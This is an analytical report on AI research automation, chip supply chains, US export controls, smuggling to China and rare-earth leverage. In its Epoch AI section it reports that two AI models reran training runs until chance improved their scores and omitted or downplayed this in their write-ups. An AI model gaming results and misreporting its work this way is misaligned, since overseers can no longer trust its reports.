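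### How much AI research AI does in 2026

All of this assumes that AI can do the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. OpenAI grouped the tasks that researchers gave agents by how long a person would have needed, and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still required at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning.

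In November OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) updated these measurements, this time estimating how often agents finished without any human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Type of task | Earlier | Latest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
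| Monitoring training runs for problems | no figure | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code to run and serve models | no figure | 25% (August to October) |

Success on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, and on the longer ones it nearly tripled. OpenAI cautioned that some of the rise may not reflect better AI, because researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The real improvement would be larger than the measured rise if researchers began delegating harder work, and smaller if they learned which jobs agents do well.

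With a success rate of 46 percent, the agents are still far from doing research alone. If a project consisted of five such tasks in a row, with no retries and no help, they would finish it about 2 percent of the time. At 79 percent per task, they would finish it about 31 percent of the time. People currently do the work the agents can't, which limits how much AI can speed up research. If people still had to do a fifth of the work at their old pace, research could go at most five times as fast, however fast the AI was.

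Use of AI agents is growing much faster than their success. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. Emberson finds the same trend in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Some of the increase comes from switching to more expensive models, and spending more on agents doesn't show that research is advancing faster.

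The research group Epoch AI has tested more directly whether AI can make a discovery. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 tried to invent a method of post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing it.

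On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and correcting for this lowers the figure to 15 percent. The improvement also seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable's technique brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups barely mentioned this or left it out. In its working notes, Fable described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Researchers would have to check such work line by line, which would use up some of the time automation was supposed to save.

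Before Epoch finished, newer models came out whose training data probably included the human paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding the method from memory, but still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 started to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. So the models had difficulty carrying out a known idea as well as coming up with a new one.

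This was a single task, and Owen and Bye note that models a year older would have done far worse. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies with a similar outcome. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Epoch's test and these case studies suggest that in 2026 AI was much better at the engineering side of research than at choosing what to try and judging whether it had worked.

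That gap may not last long. Anthropic reported that AI completed 26 percent of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure. Chan and colleagues judge that automation hasn't yet raised productivity enough to start an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

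### Better chips and more chip factories

AI already helps engineers design chips. Google, for example, has used a system called AlphaChip to arrange components on its AI chips. A better design helps AI research only after a factory has made the chips and someone has installed them, so each round of improvement takes far longer than a round of software improvement. According to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, before any such acceleration, the computing power that a dollar of AI chips buys doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less.

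New chip designs also take time to make a difference because they join a large stock of older chips. Suppose factories make a quarter as many chips in a year as are already in use. Total computing power then rises by 25 percent that year if the new chips are no better than the old ones, and by 50 percent if they are twice as powerful. Doubling the power of each new chip therefore gives only a fifth more total computing power at the end of the year than the old design would have.

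Building more factories would remove that limit, but the loop would then need machines from many places. A new chip factory takes years to build and needs lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, as well as hundreds of other specialised tools and chemicals. Robots could speed up construction, but the toolmakers and their suppliers would also have to expand.

Chip production could matter a great deal even if the software loop is too weak to sustain itself. With λ = 0.8 and β = 1, software improves more and more slowly on a fixed stock of chips. But if the stock grew by about 19 percent every six months, the extra AI researchers would make up for the increasing difficulty, and the software would keep doubling every six months. Faster growth in chips would make progress accelerate. So if r is slightly below 1, access to chip factories determines whether a leader's progress fades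 or continues. That access could also help if experiments are the bottleneck, because more chips allow more experiments.

### Robots and the rest of industry

The broadest loop starts before there are many robots. According to *The industrial explosion*, AI could first raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers. Forethought roughly estimates a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run organisations and another doubling from people moving into manual jobs, which multiply to 12 and are rounded down to 10. This gain happens only once because the supply of human workers is limited. Further growth requires robots that do the work and build more robots.

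*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that a fully automated economy could double in size about once a year. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the cognitive work that people do. Binder uses tables of how much each American industry buys from every other to calculate how fast the whole system could grow if labour were free. For example, if $100 of machines and buildings can produce about $70 of new ones a year after replacing whatever wears out, and the owners reinvest all of that output as it is produced, the $100 becomes $200 in about a year.

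In Forethought's interview *How fast is post AGI growth*, Binder argues that this estimate holds even under heavy regulation, and that scarce raw materials aren't a hard barrier. The point about materials is reasonable for an economy that has years to open new mines and find substitutes, but it is less reassuring for one country trying to expand quickly while others refuse to sell to it.

Current robot production is much slower. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that output doubles about every three years on average, although some kinds of robot are growing much faster. The parts in shortest supply are high-precision reducers, the gears that let a motor move a joint slowly and accurately. Existing supplies would allow about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, some 30 times current production. At the average rate, reaching that ceiling would take about five doublings,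 or nearly 15 years. Humanoid production could well grow faster, but beyond a certain point further growth requires new factories. Many robots also use rare-earth magnets in their motors.

The physical loop has one advantage over the software loop, because a factory that can make all of its own parts and machines can build a second factory without inventing anything. Software improves only through new ideas, which may get harder to find. This probably helps explain why Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, consider the case for self-reinforcing growth stronger in physical industry than in software. They discuss doubling times as short as a week at later stages, but these depend on technologies that don't exist yet. They also consider whether authoritarian countries could lose the race to advanced AI and still win the industrial one.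 If so, a country that led in software might not dominate the world economy.

The software loop therefore needs only existing chips, the power to run them, and human researchers until AI can replace them. The other loops depend on minerals, machines and factories in many countries.

| Loop | Inputs | Main countries supplying them now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI improves AI software | An existing stock of AI chips, electricity, data, and some human researchers for now | The United States and China have most of the leading developers and much of the computing power. Taiwan made most of the advanced chips, but their owners can keep using them without further deliveries. |
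| AI designs better chips | Everything the software loop uses, plus chip-design software, advanced chip factories and memory chips | United States (designs and design software), Taiwan (advanced chips), South Korea (memory) |
| AI and robots build more chip factories | Lithography machines and other chipmaking tools, silicon wafers, pure chemicals, construction equipment and more electricity | Netherlands (lithography), Germany (optics for lithography), United States and Japan (other tools), Japan (wafers and chemicals) |
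| AI and robots expand industry as a whole | Robots, motors, precision gears, machine tools, metals, energy, mines and factories of every kind | China (robots, motors, refined rare earths), Japan and Germany (robots, precision parts, machine tools), and mining countries such as Chile, Australia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo |

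## Which countries supply AI chips and computing power

American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips. A Taiwanese company makes them using machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, and South Korean companies supply most of the memory. Most of the finished chips go to American data centres. The United States therefore has most of the world's AI compute but could not produce it alone.

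### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips but owns no chip factories. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship about 23 million H100 equivalents in 2026, or nearly 6 million a quarter. Google, one of its main competitors, develops chips called TPUs with Broadcom, another American company. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments at 2 million H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. All these companies lay out their chips with specialised design software, most of it American.

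Factories print the design onto silicon with lithography machines. The most advanced type fires a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, and the hot tin gives off extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Mirrors then focus this light onto the silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines for sale. Zeiss makes the mirrors and Trumpf the lasers, both in Germany, and an ASML subsidiary develops the light source in San Diego. ASML delivered its first prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV in mass production until about 2019. A newcomer could learn from ASML's example but would have to replace hundreds of specialised suppliers.

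Japanese companies make about half of the world's silicon wafers, the thin discs on which chips are built. They have an even larger share of the market for photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the printed pattern, and for the machines that apply it. Photoresist lasts only months, so factories can't stockpile years' worth of it. Three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, make much of the equipment that deposits, etches and inspects the chip's layers.

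TSMC, in Taiwan, then fabricates the chips. The leading designs use its 3- and 5-nanometre processes, according to Epoch AI (the numbers are now only names for generations of technology). Samsung and Intel have comparable processes but make few of the leading AI chips. TSMC is the world's most experienced chipmaker and had large subsidies, but its first Arizona factory still took more than four years to go from announcement in May 2020 to volume production in late 2024.

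A processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips placed right beside it so that data can move quickly. TSMC joins the two in a single package. Assemblers, most of them Taiwanese, build the packages into servers in Taiwan, Mexico and Southeast Asia. According to Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*, AI-related exports in the first two months of 2026 rose 62 percent from a year earlier in Taiwan and 105 percent in South Korea.

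The servers then need electricity. OpenAI's compute drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, according to company figures cited in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Turbines and transformers have long waiting lists, but many countries can generate power. China generates more than twice as much as the United States.

Most of the shares below are approximate figures for 2025. The replacement times are rough estimates for a capable company with plenty of money.

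| Step | Main firms | Share | Time to replace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google with Broadcom (US) | Nvidia alone uses about half of the world's HBM | 2–4 years |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US), Siemens EDA (German-owned, based in the US) | About 75% | 5–10 years |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | Over 10 years |
| EUV mirrors and lasers | Zeiss, Trumpf (Germany) | 100% | Over 10 years |
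| Wafers | Shin-Etsu, Sumco (Japan) | About 50% | 3–5 years |
| EUV photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm (Japan) | About 90% | 3–5 years |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90% | 4–5 years for an experienced firm, 10 for a newcomer |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | About 80% South Korean, 20% Micron | 2–3 years for these firms, over 5 for a newcomer |
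| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Nearly all leading AI chips | 2–3 years |
| Servers | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron (Taiwan) | Most AI servers | 1–2 years |
| Gas turbines for power | GE Vernova (US), Siemens Energy (Germany), Mitsubishi Heavy Industries (Japan) | Most large turbines | 3–5 years, but other power sources exist |

### Who has the finished compute

Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. These estimates come from the chip-import database in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which relies on customs records. Customs records can track the chips because nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan, according to a Taiwanese news report on the data (何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). The same report gives an American share of 78 percent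 for the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the chips by number, but many of them are weaker models.

In an older Epoch AI count, which covered only large clusters of chips, the United States had about three-quarters of total performance in May 2025 and China had 15 percent. The two datasets measure different things, so China's share has not necessarily fallen since then. Chinese figures are also unusually uncertain. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese cluster data as a lower bound because China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

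Ownership of AI computing power is even more concentrated than its location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The companies that develop the best models often rent computing power from these five. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google.

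A country's share of compute can mean the chips on its territory, the chips its companies own or the chips its companies use. Chips in Texas that one American company rents from another are American under all three definitions. The choice of definition matters a great deal when a Malaysian company buys Nvidia chips and rents them to a Chinese developer, because the chips add to what China can do even though they are in Malaysia and belong to a Malaysian company.

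In a crisis, location probably matters most, because the host government can seize a data centre or cut off its power. An owner can refuse to renew a tenant's contract, and a tenant that loses access can take its trained models with it but needs other computers to run them. Large American-designed data centres in the Gulf would therefore add to American capability in normal times while giving Gulf governments some leverage over it.

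### American export controls in late 2026

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, added high-bandwidth memory and more types of equipment in December 2024. It also extended its "foreign direct product" rules, which let the United States control goods made abroad with American technology. Since nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools or software, these rules reach most of the industry. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government did not renew an export licence that lapsed in 2019.

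US export policy on finished chips has changed direction several times. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the rules for certain chips, allowing Nvidia to apply for licences to sell China its H200, a chip one generation behind its best. The conditions in the Federal Register limited Chinese customers to half as many of any such product as American customers received. In July, BIS (2026) gave the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies there access to advanced chips without a licence.

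Then in November the United States tightened the rules again. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from a law firm, describes a rule that took effect on 19 November:

- Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide significant compute to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, which is tiny by the standards of AI development.
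- Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need a licence, with an exception for data centres belonging to American companies.
- Foreign factories have fewer ways to show that a chip they are making for an outside designer falls outside the controls.
- The worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration announced in January 2025, and that its successor never enforced, is formally gone.

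The remote-access provision closes what had been the easiest legal route to restricted chips, though not completely. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) pointed out in early December that Chinese companies could still legally build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad.

### What China has bought and smuggled

Licensed sales to China have been small. Chinese customers had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by January 2026, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Nvidia had made about 250,000 new ones by early March, when it reportedly stopped production to wait for the Chinese government to approve imports. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped without saying why. At around $30,000 each, that would be about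 80,000 chips. Filling the orders would have had a much larger effect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* calculates that 3 million H200s would provide more compute than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

Smuggling has probably brought in far more. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of all the compute in the country. That implies China had about 2 million in total, not much more than OpenAI alone was using.

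Some of the evidence of chip smuggling to China comes from mismatched trade statistics. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Mismatches can have innocent causes, since some countries record where goods were made and others record where they came from last. Nanos and colleagues also looked at prices and found that servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far too much for ordinary servers. They estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At OpenAI's ratio of power to compute, that would be about 1.4 million H100 equivalents, near the top of Epoch AI's range, though it may include chips that arrived in 2026.

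This route may be getting harder to use. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. On 23 November the Commerce Department blacklisted seven firms in the region, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers.

### How far China's own chips have come

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Together they would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, which is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output and less than half of what Broadcom shipped in a single quarter. Huawei's newest chip has roughly half the arithmetic performance of the H100, which came out in 2022.

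Even this overstates what China can do by itself. An examination of Huawei's leading chip of 2025 found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 controls took effect, and that stockpile should run out in 2026. Of this year's 1.5 million chips, only about 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and another 750,000 use a slower kind.

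Memory is currently the main limit on Huawei's output. With only Chinese memory, that output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. After that, Huawei's weaker processors would matter more. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes them, has no EUV machines and fits about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC. China is trying to build its own EUV machines, but Epoch AI doesn't expect them until after 2030. On very optimistic assumptions about memory, Huawei might produce 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

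Huawei partly compensates for its weaker chips by connecting thousands of them into one system and using more electricity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images that the company's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia grew from 19,000 to 81,000 H100 equivalents between June 2025 and August 2026. The site needs 170 megawatts, which is about twice as much power per unit of compute as OpenAI used in 2025. It is 7 percent as large as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

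The gap between American and Chinese computing power in the coming years depends on Chinese production and American policy. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad.

| American policy | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | US lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
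| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Makes deals and lets China rent compute from American companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforces strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

The United States has the same lead in 2030 if controls are strict and Chinese production grows quickly as it does if controls are loose and production grows slowly. Controls on finished chips can therefore maintain a lead for several years, but a lasting lead also requires keeping chipmaking equipment and memory out of China. China still has substantial compute in all four combinations of controls and production growth, so the United States would have a rival even if it was far behind.

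### The smallest set of countries that could make frontier chips

The United States, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea are the smallest group of countries that could keep making frontier AI chips at about today's volume without outside help. Smaller groups would fall short for different reasons, and some would lose much more output than others.

| Group | What it lacks | When production suffers |
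| --- | --- | --- |
| China alone | EUV machines and enough high-bandwidth memory | Already |
| United States alone | Taiwanese factories and packaging plants, South Korean memory, Japanese photoresist, and Dutch and German equipment | Almost at once |
| United States and Taiwan | Japanese photoresist and South Korean memory, then Dutch and German equipment | Within months |
| United States, Taiwan and Japan | About four-fifths of the high-bandwidth memory, then new EUV machines and spare parts | Within months, and more severely after a year or more |
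| United States, Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands | About four-fifths of the high-bandwidth memory, then German mirrors and lasers for EUV machines | Within months, and more severely after a year or more |
| United States, Taiwan, Japan, the Netherlands and Germany | About four-fifths of the high-bandwidth memory | Within months, but some production continues |
| United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Germany | Taiwanese factories and packaging plants, and South Korean memory | Almost at once, with a partial recovery after 2 or 3 years |

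Five countries are enough to produce a smaller output. South Korea can drop out, because Micron makes high-bandwidth memory in Taiwan and Japan. Taiwan could drop out instead if Samsung took over fabrication, but chip designers would first need a year or two to adapt their designs to Samsung's process.

Four countries might be able to supply AI chips on their own after an interruption of a few years. Intel could make and package the processors in the United States, and Micron could expand its Japanese factories. This is the least certain case, because production would be a fraction of today's and Intel has little experience making leading AI chips for other companies.

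Any group of countries that could make AI chips without outside help would have to include the United States, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, because each carries out at least one step of production that no other country could take over within several years. All four are allies, which helps explain why they have been able to coordinate their controls on China. But because the United States depends on the other three, an American government that wanted to dominate AI against their wishes would have trouble expanding its stock of chips.

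The exercise counts companies and leaves out raw materials. More than 5 percent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy comes from China, according to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). Even a share this size can matter, because a factory can stop when it runs out of one cheap chemical. The six countries would still have to find new suppliers for some minerals.

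### Denying chips to others and using them

The Netherlands, Germany and Japan could each deny advanced chips to the rest of the world, but none of them could make such chips with its own monopoly alone. The Netherlands is the clearest example, because it makes every EUV machine but almost no AI chips. South Korea is somewhat closer to making advanced chips on its own, because Samsung makes both processors and memory, but its factories need foreign machines and chemicals.

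Whoever controlled Taiwan's chip factories could finish the chips already in production, which take roughly five months to make from a blank wafer. After that, the factories would depend on deliveries from abroad and on engineers willing to run them. Without both, holding Taiwan would mostly deny the chips to everyone else. American companies would lose their main supplier, but China would suffer too. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the American economy.

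The United States has most of the finished chips in working data centres, the only ones that can be used immediately. It can also do much to stop other countries from getting or making chips, through its chipmaking tools, design software and export rules. No other country has both advantages to nearly the same degree. The American position is therefore stronger than a list of chokepoints would suggest, at least while the existing chips remain useful.

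The chips should physically last several years. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory caused roughly 200 interruptions in 54 days. If every fault had been permanent, about 8 percent of the chips would have failed in a year at that rate, and about two-thirds would still be working after five years. Over that time, better software would increase the amount of useful work each remaining chip could do.

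A stock of chips can lose its competitive value much faster. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the world's total AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth in the computing power of newly sold chips has since slowed to about 2.5-fold a year. If the total also grows 2.5-fold a year from now on, a country that has three-quarters of it and gets no more chips would have less than half in a little over five months, 30 percent after a year and 12 percent after two. A country that started with 10 percent would have 4 percent after a year.

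If production instead stopped for everyone, as it might if Taiwan's factories closed, nobody's stock of chips would grow much, so shares of the world's compute would stay roughly the same. AI progress would slow everywhere, but the United States would keep most of the world's compute until other factories replaced the lost production, which would probably take years.

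## What control of rare earths would and would not give

China dominates the supply of rare earths. In 2025 its government restricted exports, which disrupted factories abroad and helped it win concessions from the United States. But chips and data centres need only small amounts of these metals. Rare earths would matter much more if AI led to a rapid expansion of robots and factories.

### Why the name misleads

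The 17 rare earths are chemically very similar. The most common, cerium, is about as abundant in the earth's crust as copper. According to *Rare Earths*, Johnston's (2026) summary for the US Geological Survey, deposits rich enough to mine are less common than those of most other minerals, but many countries have them. China has about half of the world's known reserves and Brazil about a quarter, yet Brazil mined only 2,000 tonnes in 2025, less than 1 percent of the world total.

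The rare earth market is small. *Rare earth elements*, a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), values it at $6.4 billion a year, less than Nvidia earns in two weeks. Neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium account for 96 percent of that value. Manufacturers use these four metals in the strongest permanent magnets, which make small, powerful motors possible. Dysprosium and terbium, which are heavy rare earths, keep the magnets working at high temperatures.

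### From mine to magnet

After miners crush and concentrate the ore, a plant dissolves it to produce a solution of mixed rare earths. Separating them is the hardest step. A refinery mixes the solution with an oily liquid that absorbs one metal slightly more readily than its neighbour in the periodic table, then repeats this dozens or hundreds of times. If each stage increased the ratio of one metal to the other by half, going from equal parts to 1,000 to 1 would take about 17 stages. The refinery has to do this for each pair of neighbours. Other plants turn the separated oxides into metal, mix it with iron and boron, grind the alloy into powder, and press and bake the powder into magnets.

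| Step | China's share | Main producers elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mining, all rare earths | 69% (2025) | United States 13%, Australia 7% |
| Mining, dysprosium and terbium | About 40% (2024) | Myanmar, over 40% |
| Refining | 85% (2025) | Malaysia, United States |
| High-strength magnets | 94% (2024) | Japan, about 5% |

The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) puts China's share of rare earth refining at over 90 percent in 2023. This figure is somewhat uncertain, because the IEA still gives "over 90%" elsewhere in its 2026 analysis.

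A country gains little from mining rare earths if it can't process the ore. In 2021 American mines produced 42,400 tonnes of rare earths, but American plants turned only 120 tonnes into compounds and metals. Most of the ore went to China. According to Johnston's figures, the American plants were producing 8,900 tonnes by 2025, so the United States has begun to close the gap between mining and processing.

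China is itself vulnerable because its refineries import much of their heavy rare earth ore from Myanmar. A rebel army captured the main mining area there in late 2024, and border closures then interrupted the supply.

### Gallium, germanium and antimony

Gallium, germanium and antimony have separate supply chains from rare earths, though news reports often group them together. Refiners get gallium mainly as a by-product of aluminium and zinc, and germanium from zinc and coal. China produces over 90 percent of the world's refined gallium. Manufacturers use gallium in power converters and lasers, germanium in optical fibre, and antimony in flame retardants, batteries and some weapons. AI processors consist mainly of silicon.

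A country with an aluminium industry can start recovering gallium without opening a mine. Purifying it for electronics is harder. According to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026), only one or two companies supply some of the specialised equipment.

### How much AI needs

Chipmakers polish wafers with cerium oxide and protect the insides of etching machines with yttrium coatings. Lithography machines use rare-earth magnets to position the wafers, and hard drives and cooling fans in data centres contain them too. Electricity generation also uses rare earths, since many wind turbines have these magnets in their generators and gas turbines have yttrium in the heat-resistant coatings on their blades.

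The IEA calculates that the 57,000 tonnes of rare-earth magnets China exported in 2025 would be enough for 6,700 AI data centres, or 8.5 tonnes each. Rare earths make up about 32 percent of the magnets' weight, so each data centre contains about 2.7 tonnes of them, roughly as much as one offshore wind turbine. The world uses about 90,000 tonnes of the four magnet metals a year.

Argus Media's *China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand* estimates that each humanoid robot uses 2 to 4 kilograms of magnets, and Adamas Intelligence's *Humanoid robotics sector accelerates on multiple commercialization fronts in March* estimates about 4 kilograms. SMM's *March Pr-Nd Drop Likely Due to Weak Demand Outlook* gives an average of 20 kilograms for industrial robots, which are bigger. The table uses 4 kilograms for a humanoid and 20 for an industrial robot.

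| What is built | Magnets (tonnes) | Rare earths in them (tonnes) | Share of a year's world supply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 AI data centres | 850 | 270 | 0.3% |
| 1 million humanoid robots | 4,000 | 1,300 | 1.4% |
| 1 million industrial robots | 20,000 | 6,300 | 7% |
| 100 million humanoid robots | 400,000 | 126,000 | 140% |

A hundred data centres would need only 3 percent of a year's supply of rare earths, even if each were ten times as large as the IEA assumes. For a hundred data centres of the size the IEA assumes, the rare earths would cost a little over $20 million at the 2025 price of neodymium, although heavy rare earths cost more. AI companies and their suppliers could therefore stockpile what they need quite cheaply, if they did so before a crisis and in the form of finished parts.

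Market participants quoted by Argus Media expect close to a million humanoid robots to be built in 2030. Each would need about as much magnet material as an electric car, and global electric car sales exceeded 17 million in 2024. A government that wanted robots quickly could redirect enough magnets from cars to build several million a year.

Countries without Chinese magnets would have far fewer magnets to redirect to robots. Magnet plants outside China can meet only about 14 percent of demand outside China, or roughly 5,000 tonnes of rare earths a year. A million humanoid robots would take about a quarter of those 5,000 tonnes. Robot makers would also need other imported parts, since *Securing the Robotics Supply Chain* (2026) finds that foreign factories still make most of the motors, sensors and wiring in robots assembled in the United States.

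### China's controls since 2023

| Date | Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2023 | Ban on exporting technology for refining rare earths and making magnets | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them | In force |
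| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths, processing equipment and some foreign-made goods | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

China introduced the April 2025 controls two days after the United States announced large new tariffs. They covered seven metals, including dysprosium and terbium. Exporters had to wait for licences, so magnet exports fell sharply in April and May. Some carmakers in the United States and Europe cut production or temporarily closed assembly lines. Exports recovered as the Chinese government granted more licences, but the licensing system for all seven metals is still in place (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026).

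The measures announced on 9 October 2025 went much further. Magnet makers had begun replacing the restricted metals with holmium, so the government restricted holmium too. From 1 December, foreign companies would also have needed a Chinese licence to export goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1 percent of them, or if their makers had used Chinese rare-earth technology. The United States had long used similar rules for chips. China's commerce ministry said it would review applications involving advanced chips, or AI with potential military uses, case by case.

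Nobody knows how well China could have enforced this. Many manufacturers can't say exactly which rare earths are in their own products. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, China suspended the new measures for a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports a similar extension for gallium, germanium and antimony.

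Average prices barely reflect the disruption. Neodymium oxide cost $73 a kilogram in 2025, up from $56 in 2024 but far below the $134 of 2022. Buyers outside China often paid more than these averages, and some couldn't get magnets at any price. A shortage is worse for carmakers than a high price, because they can't finish a car without magnets, while the IEA calculates that tripling rare earth prices would add just 0.1 percent to the car's cost.

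The IEA estimates that the October measures, if fully enforced, would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, including over $350 billion for data centres. This is a worst case, because it assumes that China refuses the licences and counts the full sale price of every affected product, even cars that contain a few hundred grams of magnets.

### What the pressure achieved

The controls influenced American chip policy. In May 2025 the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China, and in July it lifted the restrictions after China agreed to speed up rare earth licences. In July it also let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weakened AI chip it had blocked in April. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said this was part of the deal over magnets. In November 2025 the United States suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to companies majority-owned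 by blacklisted firms, as part of a deal in which China suspended its October measures.

Nvidia was also lobbying to sell the H20, so rare earths may not fully explain that decision. China has traded rare earths for some relief from the chip controls, but so far not for EUV machines or Nvidia's best chips, which it would need to catch up. The threat of renewed rare earth controls also did not stop the United States from restricting Chinese companies' access to rented computing power on 19 November 2026, ten days after China's short extension.

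### Japan after 2010

China had put similar pressure on Japan fifteen years earlier. In September 2010 the Japanese coast guard arrested the captain of a Chinese trawler near disputed islands. Japan released him on 24 September, but companies reported that rare earth shipments were interrupted for about two months. The Chinese government denied imposing an embargo. It had already cut its export quotas for all countries that summer, and some prices rose as much as tenfold.

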